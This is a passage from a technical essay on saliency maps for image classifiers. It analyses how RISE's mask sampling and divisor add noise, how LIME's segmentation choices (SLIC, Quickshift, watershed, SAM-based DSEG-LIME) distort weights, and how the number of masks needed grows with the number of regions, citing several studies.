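where f̄ is the average class score over the N masked images. Every pixel loses the same amount and is divided by the same number. Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so they come out the same for both maps.

### What a score for each pixel means

A RISE map of a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 scores, but each mask comes from only 49 random on-or-off choices. Neighbouring pixels are nearly always visible or hidden together, so their scores are nearly equal.

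A simple case shows how far the map spreads the evidence. Suppose the class score is 0.9 if one particular pixel is visible and 0.1 if it is hidden, and nothing else matters. Suppose also that the masks have sharp edges, 32-pixel cells and random shifts. That pixel scores 0.9, and pixels far away score 0.5. A pixel d pixels to the right of it falls in the same cell with probability 1 − d/32, so its score is

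S = 0.5 + 0.4 · (1 − d/32), for d up to 32.

The score falls linearly, to 0.7 at a distance of 16 pixels and 0.5 at 32. The evidence is one pixel wide, but the peak in the map is 32 pixels wide at half its height. Subtracting the average score when a pixel is hidden doesn't help, because the class score is higher when the pixels around the peak are visible, since the evidence pixel is often visible with them.

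Suppose instead that two such pixels in the same row each add 0.4 to the class score. The map is then the sum of two peaks of this shape. If the pixels are less than 32 pixels apart, one peak falls exactly as fast as the other rises, so the map shows a hump with a flat top, as if the evidence formed a continuous bar. A dip appears between the pixels only when they are more than a cell apart. Two eyes 20 pixels apart would therefore look like one feature, however many masks RISE used.

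With soft edges, the enlarged mask contains values between 0 and 1, and the formula no longer gives an exact conditional average. If a pixel is 30% visible in a masked image, the classifier receives a dimmed version of it, and the image's class score gets a weight of 0.3 in that pixel's score. If the class score rises in proportion to the visibility of the single important pixel, the peak drops from 0.9 to about 0.68 and widens from 32 to about 46 pixels at half its height. Two important pixels then need to be about 43 pixels apart for the map to show separate peaks. Real classifiers don't respond in exact proportion, so these figures are only a guide.

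The random shifts still centre the peak on the important pixel wherever it lies, whereas a fixed grid with sharp edges would give the same score to the entire cell containing that pixel. A RISE map can therefore show the position of an isolated piece of evidence more precisely than its size or shape.

### Noise from the divisor

Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some RISE maps are noisy, especially for photographs with objects of different sizes, and attribute this partly to the limited sample of masks. Some of the noise comes from the divisor in the published formula, N · E[M(u)], which is the expected number of masks that show pixel u rather than the actual number. The size of this effect can be derived from the formula without an experiment.

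Suppose the masks are binary, p = 0.5, and the class score is c for every masked image. No pixel matters, and all of them should score c. If K of the N masks show pixel u, the estimate is

Ŝ(u) = c · K / (N/2).

K follows a binomial distribution with mean N/2 and standard deviation √N/2. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but it has a standard deviation of

c / √N.

For c = 0.9, the standard deviation of a pixel's score is about 0.01 with N = 8,000 masks and 0.014 with N = 4,000. With 8,000 masks, about 95% of pixels would be visible between 3,910 and 4,090 times, so their scores would range from about 0.88 to 0.92 even though the classifier returned 0.9 every time. Pixels in the same cell appear together and so have similar errors, which form patches about the size of a cell instead of fine speckle. A program that stretches each map to fill its colour scale would show these patches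 as vividly as real evidence.

Dividing by the actual count removes this noise:

Ŝ(u) = Σ f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(u) / Σ M_i(u).

If the class score is a constant c, every pixel gets a score of exactly c. The change needs no extra queries and also works for soft masks. Soft edges already reduce the noise by about a third, to 0.007 in the example with 8,000 masks, because a pixel's visibility varies less when it can take values between 0 and 1. But they reduce the contrast between evidence and background by an even larger fraction.

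Some noise remains with the new divisor because the class score itself varies from mask to mask. For the grass in the dog example, with 8,000 random binary masks, the new divisor would reduce the standard deviation from 0.0076 to 0.0048. Hatakeyama and colleagues' subtraction removes none of the divisor noise, since it only shifts and stretches the published map. With p = 0.5, it doubles both the noise and the contrast.

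At 8,000 masks the divisor noise is about 1% of the average class score. In the two traffic-sign maps, the gap between the highest and lowest pixel was more than a third of the average, so noise of that size would hardly matter. It matters more for a classifier whose score stays high whatever is hidden, because the true differences between pixels are then small. It also grows when there are fewer masks or when they hide more of the image. For any keep probability, the standard deviation is

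c · √((1 − p) / (pN)).

DIANNA divides by N and p, not by the actual number of masks that keep the pixel. With its default of 1,000 masks, the noise is about 3% of c if p is 0.5, and 9% if the automatic search gives a p of 0.1.

With its default settings, Facebook's code resets its random number generator to the same seed each time, so a second run draws the same masks and returns the same map. To test stability, the user has to change the seed.

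*Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023) tested division by the actual sum of mask values in a related method for object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. The method builds its masks from superpixels at five scales, with 800 masks per scale. The new divisor made the maps look cleaner, raising the share of importance that fell inside the object's box from 32.5% to 35.5%. It hardly changed their measured faithfulness, as the difference between the insertion and deletion scores rose only from 88.08% to 88.14%. With 8,000 masks instead of 800, there would be even less noise for the correction to remove.

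## What happens when a segment does not match the object?

RISE shifts its grid at random for every mask, so the cell boundaries keep moving. LIME uses the same segments for every mask, so a badly placed boundary affects every masked image in the same way. Using more masks cannot correct this, because it only brings the weights closer to the values they converge to for those segments. The full title of Pihlgren and Främling's paper states that segmentation and smoothing affect explanation quality more than the choice of method does.

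### One dog, differently divided

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a class score of 1 when the dog in it is visible and 0 when the dog is hidden, regardless of the rest of the image. Suppose also that LIME shows each segment with probability 0.5, counts all masks equally and uses unlimited samples. A segment's weight is then the average score when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden.

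If the dog is exactly one segment, the two averages are 1 and 0, so the weight is 1. This weight is the dog's total effect, but the map doesn't show which part of the dog mattered. If the classifier relied only on the face, and the face made up a tenth of the dog, the precision would be 0.1.

If the dog shares its segment with a stretch of road, the weight is still 1, because hiding the segment hides the whole dog. Every pixel in the segment gets that weight, including the road. If the dog fills 30% of the segment, the precision is 0.3, even for a classifier that uses every pixel of the dog. The linear model still fits the scores perfectly, so this error does not lower R² from 1. Keak (2026), in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Visual Explainability Methods for Image Classification*, shows this with a photograph of a golden retriever. With 30 segments, some covered both the dog and the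 road behind it, and LIME highlighted those segments in full. With 100 segments, the dog and the road were in separate segments.

A shared segment can also hide evidence. Suppose a dog adds 0.4 to the class score and a cat beside it subtracts 0.3. They would get weights of 0.4 and −0.3 in separate segments, but a single weight of 0.1 in a shared one, which suggests that neither animal matters much.

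The opposite mistake is to split the dog into k segments. The weights then depend on how the parts work together:

- **The effects add up.** Each part contributes 1/k to the score, whatever else is visible, so each weight is 1/k.
- **Any one part is enough.** When a given part is visible, the score is always 1. When it is hidden, the score is 0 only if the other k − 1 parts are hidden too, which happens with probability 1/2^(k−1). The average is then 1 − 1/2^(k−1), and the weight is the difference, 1/2^(k−1).
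- **All parts are necessary.** This is the case of Garreau and Mardaoui's bright-shape classifier, where each weight is also 1/2^(k−1), the probability that the other k − 1 parts are all visible.

Some classifiers fall between these extremes and need at least r of the k parts. A part then changes the score only in masks that show exactly r − 1 of the others. The probability of such a mask is the number of ways to choose r − 1 parts from k − 1, divided by 2^(k−1). For example, if two of four parts are enough, the weight is 3/8.

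| Weight of each part | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Any one part is enough | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| All parts are necessary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| At least half of the parts are necessary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.273 |

Splitting an object into several segments therefore doesn't always push their weights below an equal share, but the weights fall far below it when the segments duplicate one another or are useless alone.

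Splitting an object into several segments can rank strong evidence below weak evidence. Suppose any visible part of the dog adds 0.8 to the score, and a leash adds 0.15. If the dog and the leash are one segment each, their weights are 0.8 and 0.15. If the segmentation cuts the dog into four and leaves the leash whole, each part of the dog gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1, and the leash ranks first. A user who looked only at the top segment would conclude that the classifier recognised the dog by its leash.

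The four weights add up to 0.4, but the dog's full effect is 0.8. Hiding all four parts at once measures the full effect with one extra query. A second query, with only one part hidden, shows why the weights were small. The score stays the same if any one part is enough for the full score, and drops by the full 0.8 if all four are necessary.

### How the algorithms draw boundaries

The algorithms that people usually combine with LIME have no information about dogs or leashes. They work from the colours and positions of pixels.

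Quickshift finds dense groups in the space of colour and position by linking each pixel to a nearby one where the density is higher. Its parameters control the number and size of segments only indirectly, although Schallner and colleagues write that it offers no control over either. The kernel size sets how broadly the algorithm measures density, and the maximum distance sets the longest link it keeps. Increasing either tends to produce fewer, larger segments.

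SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) lets the user choose the approximate number of segments, d. It places d centres on a regular grid with a spacing of h = √(P/d), where P is the number of pixels. For 100 segments in a 224 × 224 image, h is 22.4 pixels. Each pixel joins the centre with the smallest distance

D = √(c² + m² · (s/h)²),

where c is the difference in colour, s is the distance in pixels and m is a setting called compactness. SLIC then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats both steps until the centres settle. With m = 10, being one grid spacing away counts as much as a colour difference of 10. A higher m gives neater, more even segments, but they follow the edges in the picture less closely. SLIC compares a pixel only with centres within about one spacing of it, which keeps the segments similar in size.

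Felzenszwalb's algorithm starts with every pixel as its own segment. It merges two neighbouring segments if the colour difference between them is small compared with the differences inside them. A clear sky may become one large segment, while a patterned carpet ends up as dozens. The user can set a minimum segment size and a scale, but not the number of segments. Raising the scale favours larger segments.

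Compact watershed treats the picture as a landscape in which sharp changes of brightness are ridges. It floods the landscape from a chosen number of starting points, or markers, and draws a boundary where two floods meet. The ordinary watershed algorithm can produce sprawling segments. The compact version makes them more regular by also considering distance from the marker. The number of markers controls the size of the segments.

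None of these rules depends on the classifier. A white dog in snow is likely to share a segment with its background, while a zebra's stripes may end up in many different segments. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) describes other difficult cases, such as a building behind tree branches or an X-ray in which neighbouring organs are almost equally bright. Keak cites research showing that image networks tend to rely more on texture, such as fur, than on shape. A texture consists of changes in colour, so an algorithm that groups pixels of similar colour may split the pattern that the classifier uses. Segmentation can also fail on documents. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) found that colour-based segments often obscured printed identification codes that the classifier relied on.

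### Malaria parasites and human outlines

Schallner and colleagues used microscope images of blood cells to test how much the segmentation algorithm matters. They trained a ResNet50 network to distinguish malaria-infected cells from healthy ones, and it classified 96.4% of the test images correctly. They then chose 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of infection, and people marked the area they considered relevant. The network classified 85 of these cells as infected.

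For those 85 images, the researchers compared the human area with the single segment that LIME gave the highest weight. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, here counting pixels instead of superpixels.

| Algorithm | Mean Jaccard index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, standard version | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
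| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Standard Quickshift matched the areas people outlined least, and compact watershed matched them most. The table exaggerates the difference between the algorithms, because the researchers tuned the settings of everything except standard Quickshift to maximise this average. Tuning alone raised Quickshift from 0.52 to 0.89, a larger gain than switching from tuned Quickshift to any other algorithm. The tuned scores show how closely each algorithm can match the outlines with the right settings, which a user without outlines would not know.

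The top values are surprisingly high. An index of 0.98 requires a segment to trace a small, hand-marked spot almost perfectly, and the standard deviation implies that this happened in nearly every image. The calculation may also have counted pixels outside both the segment and the spot as agreement. If so, a segment covering 1% of the image would score 0.98 even if it completely missed a spot of the same size, and algorithms with small segments would do well automatically. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits the ranking, since compact watershed divided the images into very small, even segments.

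Even a correct overlap score would measure agreement with people, not faithfulness to the network. The researchers did not hide the marked areas to see whether the class score fell. If the network recognised infected cells by a difference in the staining around the parasite, a faithful map would highlight that staining and get a low overlap score. A good match is still some evidence, because LIME had to pick the segment with the parasite out of many others using only the network's scores. But it is stronger evidence that the network uses the parasite than that one segmentation describes the network better than another.

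Schallner and colleagues expect compact watershed to do worse when the important features are large and uneven, and think Felzenszwalb's algorithm might then be the best choice. They planned a second test on stressed tobacco plants but gave it up because the network classified only half of the test images correctly. A visual comparison in *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reversed their ranking of Quickshift and SLIC, with Quickshift capturing parts of the target that SLIC missed.

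### Segments drawn by the user

If an algorithm can't find the right boundary, a person can draw it. LIMEcraft, a tool by Hryniewska and colleagues, lets a user outline an area or upload an existing outline, for example from a medical dataset in which doctors have marked the lesions. It then divides the inside and the outside separately with K-means, which groups pixels by assigning each one to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. No segment can therefore cross the outline and combine part of a skin lesion with the skin around it.

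The lesion may still be split into several segments, because LIMEcraft suggests segment counts that keep segments about the same size inside and outside the outline. If the lesion covers 20% of the image and the user wants 50 segments, it suggests ten inside and 40 outside. If the classifier can recognise the lesion from any one of the ten pieces, each piece would get only 1/512 of the lesion's effect. The user can avoid this by choosing a single segment for the inside, but the explanation then won't show which part of the lesion mattered.

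A hand-drawn outline also reflects what the user already suspects. If the user outlines the lesion but not a ruler at the edge of the photograph, K-means segments the rest of the image and may merge the ruler with the skin. The map would then show only a vague patch of background, even if the classifier depended on the ruler.

LIMEcraft lets the user change the colour, shape or position of the outlined area as well as hide it. Hryniewska and colleagues tried this on a skin-lesion classifier that was right 64.6% of the time across seven classes. The classifier gave one image a 54.8% probability of being a common mole. After they changed the lesion's colour, it gave a 99.8% probability to a different benign growth. When they removed the hairs from the original image, the probability of a mole fell to 33.5%, and melanoma became the most likely class. As with the sepia tint, switching segments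 on and off could not have shown that the colour mattered, however well the segments fitted the lesion.

### Segments from a foundation model

Drawing outlines by hand is impractical for thousands of images. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, replaced the colour-based algorithms with Segment Anything (SAM), a foundation model, meaning a large network trained on broad data for use in many tasks. SAM has learned from a vast collection of images where objects and their parts begin and end. The resulting version of LIME is called DSEG-LIME, and it prepares the segments in four steps:

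1. Prompt SAM with a grid of 32 × 32 points, which returns a set of areas that may overlap.
2. Remove areas smaller than 500 pixels.
3. Arrange the rest in a tree, so that a door or a windscreen comes under the car that contains it.
4. Take the top level of the tree and give any leftover pixels to the nearest segment.

LIME then scores these segments as usual. SAM supplies only the boundaries and does not otherwise affect LIME's weights. A user who wants more detail can split the most important segments into their parts and run LIME again.

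The main experiment used 100 images, 97 of them real photographs, and the EfficientNetB4 network. LIME used 256 masked images per explanation and displayed at most three segments. The researchers adjusted the four colour-based algorithms to produce about as many segments as SAM, and the average was 21 per image. They also asked 87 people to rate explanations of 20 of the images on a scale from 1 to 5.

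| Result with standard LIME | SAM | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images whose prediction changed when the explanation was hidden | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| Images whose prediction survived when only the explanation was visible | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Compactness (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Incremental deletion (lower is better) | 1.12 | 0.81 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
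| Average user rating | 4.16 | 3.01 | 1.99 | 3.25 | 2.59 |

SAM's clearest advantage is in the first row, where hiding its segments changed the prediction for 72 images, compared with 39 for SLIC. In the second row, the two are almost equal, and watershed is slightly ahead of both. So the segments LIME picked with SLIC were often sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. This is expected when three segments cover only part of an object and the rest of it still supports the class. SAM more often puts the whole object in one segment, so hiding that segment removes all the parts that support the class at once.

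Part of the gap may arise because SAM's explanations covered somewhat more of the image than the others, judging by compactness, which appears to be the average share of the image that an explanation covers. The number of segments also matters. With only 21, SLIC has to use large blocks, and Keak's golden retriever shared segments with the road even when there were 30. Giving every algorithm the same number of segments prevents one from winning just by using fewer, but it also tests the colour-based algorithms at a coarse setting.

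SAM's advantage over SLIC varied with the classifier. When Knab and colleagues repeated the hiding test on other networks, SAM scored 56 and SLIC 40 on ResNet-101, 82 and 74 on a vision transformer, and 67 and 64 on ConvNeXt.

Incremental deletion removes segments from most to least important until the predicted class changes, and measures the area under the confidence curve up to that point. With standard LIME, SAM did worse than SLIC and watershed. It did best, at 0.44 to 0.50, with three modified versions of LIME that change the sampling or the fit. With standard LIME, SAM also did worse than SLIC on the vision transformer and ConvNeXt. Knab and colleagues present incremental deletion as a strength of their approach, but their results for standard LIME don't support this.

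SAM did best in the user ratings, where its explanation was the top choice in 1,042 of 1,740 comparisons. Participants judged how well each explanation fitted their intuition and the predicted class. They could not know which pixels the network had used, so a neat outline of the right object would have pleased them whether or not the network had used that object. Knab and colleagues ran the other tests because, as they acknowledge, an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works.

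The DSEG-LIME paper also compares the method with Explain Any Concept, which uses SAM's segments with a different calculation based on Shapley values. On 50 images and a ResNet, hiding the explanation changed 38 predictions with Explain Any Concept and 27 with DSEG-LIME, so good segment boundaries evidently don't make up for a weaker calculation. However, Explain Any Concept took about 40 times as long and can't be applied to every classifier, since it uses the network's internal representations.

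### Do semantic segments assume that the classifier uses whole objects?

Even when a segment outlines an object perfectly, the classifier's scores still determine its weight, so a perfectly outlined dog gets a weight near zero if hiding it barely changes the score. If SAM outlined the snow as a separate segment, LIME could reveal that a classifier recognises wolves by snow, perhaps more clearly than with superpixels that divide the snow into dozens of pieces.

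But semantic segments assume that the evidence has the same boundaries as an object or one of its named parts. This assumption can fail, as in the photograph where a tennis player's shorts were enough for the network to predict "racket". DSEG-LIME's tree puts clothing under the person who wears it, so the first explanation would highlight the whole player. A reader might conclude that the network associates rackets with people, even though the shorts were enough for the prediction.

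In an experiment by Knab and colleagues, EfficientNetB4 labelled a cross between a horse and a zebra as "zebra", and the first explanation highlighted the entire animal. After DSEG-LIME divided the animal into parts, the second explanation highlighted areas with zebra-like stripes. The whole-animal segment had hidden the role of the stripes, which was the most useful fact about the prediction. The finer division worked because SAM happened to separate the striped areas. For a banana, which SAM did not divide any further, both explanations were the same.

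SAM also lost most of its lead when the segments were smaller parts. With the second level of the tree, hiding the explanation changed the prediction for 45 images instead of 72, although the explanations had almost the same average compactness, 0.16. The prediction stayed the same for just 63 images when only the explanation was visible, fewer than with SLIC. Much of the original advantage therefore seems to come from removing whole objects at once. The classifier's prediction does depend on something in the object, but this doesn't show that the evidence has the same boundary as the object.

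DSEG-LIME can still produce the shared segments it was meant to avoid. SAM sometimes leaves parts of an image unassigned, and DSEG-LIME's last step attaches them to the nearest segment. If SAM outlined a wolf but not the snow around it, the snow would become part of the wolf's segment, and LIME could not score the two separately. A printed code smaller than 500 pixels, about 22 × 22, would merge with its surroundings in the same way. SAM can also find no boundaries at all. For a hermit crab on sand, it returned the whole image as one segment, while LIME with SLIC segments still produced a partial explanation.

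Dividing the important segments further doesn't solve this completely, because DSEG-LIME refines only those with the highest weights in the first round. If one part of an object raises the class score and another lowers it by the same amount, the whole object gets a weight near zero. DSEG-LIME then leaves it undivided, and neither part appears in the explanation.

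## How many regions should be scored?

Dividing an image into smaller regions lets the map follow the evidence more closely. But each region then has a smaller effect on the class score, so LIME or RISE needs more masks to tell that effect from chance, and the number can grow quickly. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues point out in *SWAG* that users of either method should send more masked images to the classifier when they increase the number of regions.

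### Smaller cells follow the object more closely

Suppose a 224 × 224 image contains a square object 112 pixels wide, and the classifier uses all of the object and nothing else. A regular grid divides the image into cells of side s, and the object's edges don't line up with the grid. If the map highlights every cell that touches the object, the highlighted square is on average one cell wider than the object, so

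precision ≈ (112 / (112 + s))².

This gives a precision of 0.60 for 49 cells, 0.77 for 196 and 0.87 for 784. With 49 cells, the object may touch between 16 and 25 of them depending on its position, so the precision can range from 0.77 down to 0.49. A precision of 0.95 would require nearly 6,000 cells, each about 3 pixels wide.

The map could instead highlight only the cells that lie entirely inside the object. Its precision would then be 1, but with 49 cells it would miss about 49% of the object. That share would fall to about 27% with 196 cells and 14% with 784.

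Precision depends on the size of the cells relative to the object, so no single number of regions is best for all images. An object 28 pixels wide, a quarter of the width in the example, needs 8-pixel cells for a precision of 0.60. With 32-pixel cells, its precision would be 0.22. Hartley and colleagues may have found an example of this. Their method, which scores about 300 superpixels, had better deletion scores than LIME in every test except the one that used photographs of dogs with a ResNet50 network. They believe that LIME's superpixels happened to match the dogs' heads, while their method picked out the eyes and mouths.

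### Smaller cells need more masks

The 112-pixel object covers a quarter of the image, or about d/4 cells. If showing the whole object raises the class score by 0.8, and its cells contribute equally and independently, each cell adds 0.8 / (d/4) = 3.2/d.

The class score also varies in ways that a sum of separate effects can't capture. Suppose this leftover variation, the residual, has a standard deviation of 0.2 and behaves like random noise. If each cell is visible with probability 0.5 and all masks count equally, the standard error of a least-squares weight (its typical sampling error) is about

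0.2 / (0.5 · √N) = 0.4 / √N.

The 0.5 is the standard deviation of a switch that is on half of the time. A cell's effect equals two standard errors when 3.2/d = 0.8/√N, which gives

N = (d/4)².

| Cells | Cell side (pixels) | Precision | Effect of one object cell | Masks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 32 | 0.60 | 0.065 | 150 |
| 196 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.016 | 2,401 |
| 784 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.004 | 38,416 |

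The number of masks needed grows with the square of the number of cells that share the evidence. Halving the cell side quadruples the number of cells, so it multiplies the number of masks by 16. On the same grid, a small object needs fewer masks than a large one.

The standard error of 0.4/√N applies when there are many more masks than cells. Otherwise, fitting d weights uses up a noticeable part of the data, and adding d to the result is a reasonable correction. This raises the first figure from 150 to about 200 and hardly changes the last. With the correction, the LIME package's 1,000 masks would be enough for about 120 cells in the example, well above Quickshift's average of 60 superpixels.

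Two standard errors is a lenient threshold. About half of the object's own cells would fall below it because of sampling error. About 2% of the cells outside the object would exceed it by chance (one cell on the coarsest grid and 13 on the finest). Requiring four standard errors would quadruple the number of masks needed.

### What the example leaves out

A classifier normally returns the same score for the same image, so the residual comes from interactions between cells, not from measurement noise. If the cells' effects added up exactly, there would be no residual, and 50 suitably varied masks would determine the 49 weights and the constant without error.

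The example also keeps the residual at 0.2 for every grid, which may be too high for small cells. With many small cells, every mask shows close to half of the object, so the score varies less. The standard deviation of the additive part falls from 0.11 with 49 cells to 0.03 with 784. If the residual shrank by the same factor, the number of masks needed would grow in proportion to the number of cells, to 600 for 196 cells and 2,401 for 784.

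Other interactions require many more masks. Suppose the object covers 12 cells, and any one of them left visible is enough for the full 0.8. A random mask hides all 12 once in 4,096 draws on average, so finding the effect at two standard errors would take about 16,000 masks instead of 150. If the object covered 49 cells, no practical number of masks would be enough.

A classifier that needs most of the object causes the opposite problem. Suppose it recognises the object only when at least 70% of the object's cells are visible. If the object covers 12 cells, about 73 of 1,000 random masks show enough of it. If it covers 49, only about two do, and if it covers 196, none do. Every masked image then gets the same score, so LIME can't estimate which regions matter.

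Rashid and colleagues found this flattening in real photographs. They used Quickshift to divide each of 150 ImageNet images into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels, and ran LIME ten times on each version with 1,000 masks. In one photograph, the network recognised a hyena with a probability of 99%. With 50 superpixels, LIME gave some areas clearly larger weights than others. As the number of superpixels rose, the class scores covered a narrower range, and the weights became smaller and more alike. For some other photographs with 200 superpixels, nearly all masked images scored close to zero, so more masks of the same kind would mostly add more scores near zero.

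In *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, Chaves also found no benefit from finer segments in two photographs, one of a lion and one of a sticking plaster. She suspects that the regression had too few masks for so many superpixels. The plaster had a second problem, because it still looked like a plaster when filled with its average colour. This is weak evidence, since it rests on two maps judged by eye.

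### Finer grids on scanned documents

Telnoff and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 scanned pages from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 16 types of document, and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which the network often confused with one another.

A text-recognition program drew a box around each piece of text. Some versions of LIME used only these boxes as segments, while others also divided the rest of the page with a grid. Each mask kept each segment visible with probability 0.5 and turned the hidden ones black. The researchers tried between 100 and 8,000 masks and fitted the weights by least squares without a penalty. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between repeated runs, which is 1 if every run puts the segments in the same order.

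The last column below is the insertion score minus the deletion score. If both tests used the same black baseline, this difference is the SRG, which averages zero for a random ranking.

| Segments | Stability | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
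| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |

These figures come from the paper's table, but the paper's text gives 0.389 as the deletion score of the plain 4 × 4 grid and swaps the deletion scores of SLIC and Quickshift.

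The four versions that combine text boxes with a grid of 4 × 4 or finer best test the effect of the number of regions, because the text boxes stay the same. As the grid became finer, stability fell from 0.843 to 0.615 and insertion from 0.522 to 0.266. Deletion improved between the 4 × 4 and 10 × 10 grids and then barely changed. The difference between insertion and deletion fell at every step, so the rankings became less informative overall.

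The fall in stability gives a rough check on the formula. If two runs have a correlation of r, the variance of the noise in the weights is about (1 − r)/r times the variance of the real differences between the weights. This ratio doubled from 0.31 with the 10 × 10 grid to 0.63 with the 30 × 10 grid, while the number of grid cells tripled. Unless there were several hundred text boxes on a page, the number of masks needed seems to have grown more slowly than the square of the number of regions. This growth is closer to the version of the example in which the residual shrinks with the cells.

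R² rose slightly between the 10 × 10 and 30 × 10 grids, even though the maps got worse. Overfitting may explain this, if the researchers calculated R² on the same masks they used to fit the model. A model with 300 weights would reach an R² of about 0.3 on 1,000 scores of pure noise. Overfitting may also explain why Quickshift had a higher R² than SLIC, although its ranking was barely better than a random one. The version with a single background region had the highest R², and its ranking did worse than a random order would on average.

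Text boxes alone had the best insertion and deletion scores, but the reason isn't entirely clear. There were fewer regions than in the combined versions, they matched the layout of the page, and they didn't cover the blank areas. If those areas stayed white throughout, the masked pages would have looked more like real documents than pages with large black patches, which could improve the insertion score by itself. The plain 4 × 4 grid ignores the layout, but it was the most stable version and had a higher insertion score than either superpixel algorithm, so having few regions seems to help even if they are badly placed.

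An explanation with few regions can still miss small evidence. Earlier research had found that classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP often rely on identification codes printed on the pages. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand, and LIME with text boxes ranked such a code first in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its rank averaged about 39 and was 71 in one case. The researchers attribute this to superpixels that combined the code with the surrounding background.

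The comparison favours text boxes somewhat, because the researchers selected the 15 documents based on which region text boxes had ranked first. Any second method would probably rank the code lower on documents chosen this way. Covering only the code and running the network again would show how much each prediction depended on it.

### Does a RISE map settle down?

RISE doesn't fit weights, but small effects are hard to detect there too. Its published formula multiplies each mask by the whole class score, so the noise depends on the score's size as well as its variation. If the score averages 0.45 over the masked images in the example with the 112-pixel object, the root mean square of the scores is about 0.5, which replaces the residual's 0.2 in the standard error. This multiplies the number of masks needed by 6.25, to about 940, 15,000 and 240,000 for the three grids, assuming sharp-edged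 cells that don't shift. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of masks that actually show it would remove most of this increase.

By this estimate, the 8,000 masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used would be more than enough for a 7 × 7 grid and just about enough for a 12 × 12 grid. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, found that grids finer than 12 × 12 gave noisy maps unless he used more than 10,000 masks. The estimate matches his result so closely partly by luck, since the effect sizes in the example are invented.

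Brunke, Agrawal and George tested convergence directly in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* and found that only 389 of 1,000 RISE maps converged, a much less encouraging result. They explained ResNet-50's top prediction for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a 7 × 7 grid and p = 0.5. They ran RISE three times on each photograph, each time with an independent set of 32,768 masks, about four times the usual number.

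The researchers counted a map as converged if the L2 distance between any two of its three versions was below 2,000. Over 50,176 pixels, a distance of 2,000 means a typical difference of about 9 units per pixel. Maps with values from 0 to 1 can be at most 224 apart, so they must have used a larger scale. If it ran from 0 to 255, that difference was about 3.5% of the range.

They chose a threshold of 2,000 because it was the most common distance in their histogram, and they confirmed by looking at the maps that it gave good results. But a threshold at the peak of a histogram will usually exclude many images. The other 611 maps therefore weren't necessarily useless, and a somewhat higher threshold could have given a count very different from 389.

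Sakowicz's results show how much the apparent agreement between RISE runs depends on the measure. He ran RISE repeatedly on 200 photographs with the same network, grid size and p, but only 4,000 masks. The average structural similarity between runs, a measure that equals 1 for identical images, was 0.9993. One possible explanation is that he compared the maps without stretching them to fill a fixed range. If every pixel scores close to 0.5, two maps are almost identical on the original scale even when the small differences between pixels form different patterns in each map. Stretching the maps would make that disagreement visible.

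### Why five goldfish need a lower p

One photograph whose map failed to converge showed several goldfish. Brunke and colleagues suggest that with half of the image visible, a mask nearly always showed at least one fish, so the class score was always high. The map did converge with p = 0.1, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768.

Suppose an image has five fish, each in its own cell, and any one of them is enough for a class score of c. With p = 0.5, a fish scores c and the background scores 0.97c, because a random mask hides all five fish only 1 time in 32. With p = 0.1, a random mask hides all five 59% of the time, so the background scores only 0.41c. The published formula also produces more noise at the lower p, but the gap between fish and background grows by more than the noise does. With 32,768 masks, the gap is about 6 times the noise in a fish's score at p = 0.5, and about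 36 times at p = 0.1.

Changing the grid size didn't reliably make the maps converge. The researchers tried 5 × 5, 7 × 7, 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 grids on the goldfish photograph, and none of the maps converged with p at 0.5 or above. For two photographs of dogs, increasing the grid from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 gave clearer peaks on the individual animals, but the difference between runs grew for one photograph and shrank for the other. The researchers found no link between the best grid and the size of the object, and settings that converged could still give noticeably different maps.

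### From 16 to 81 cells

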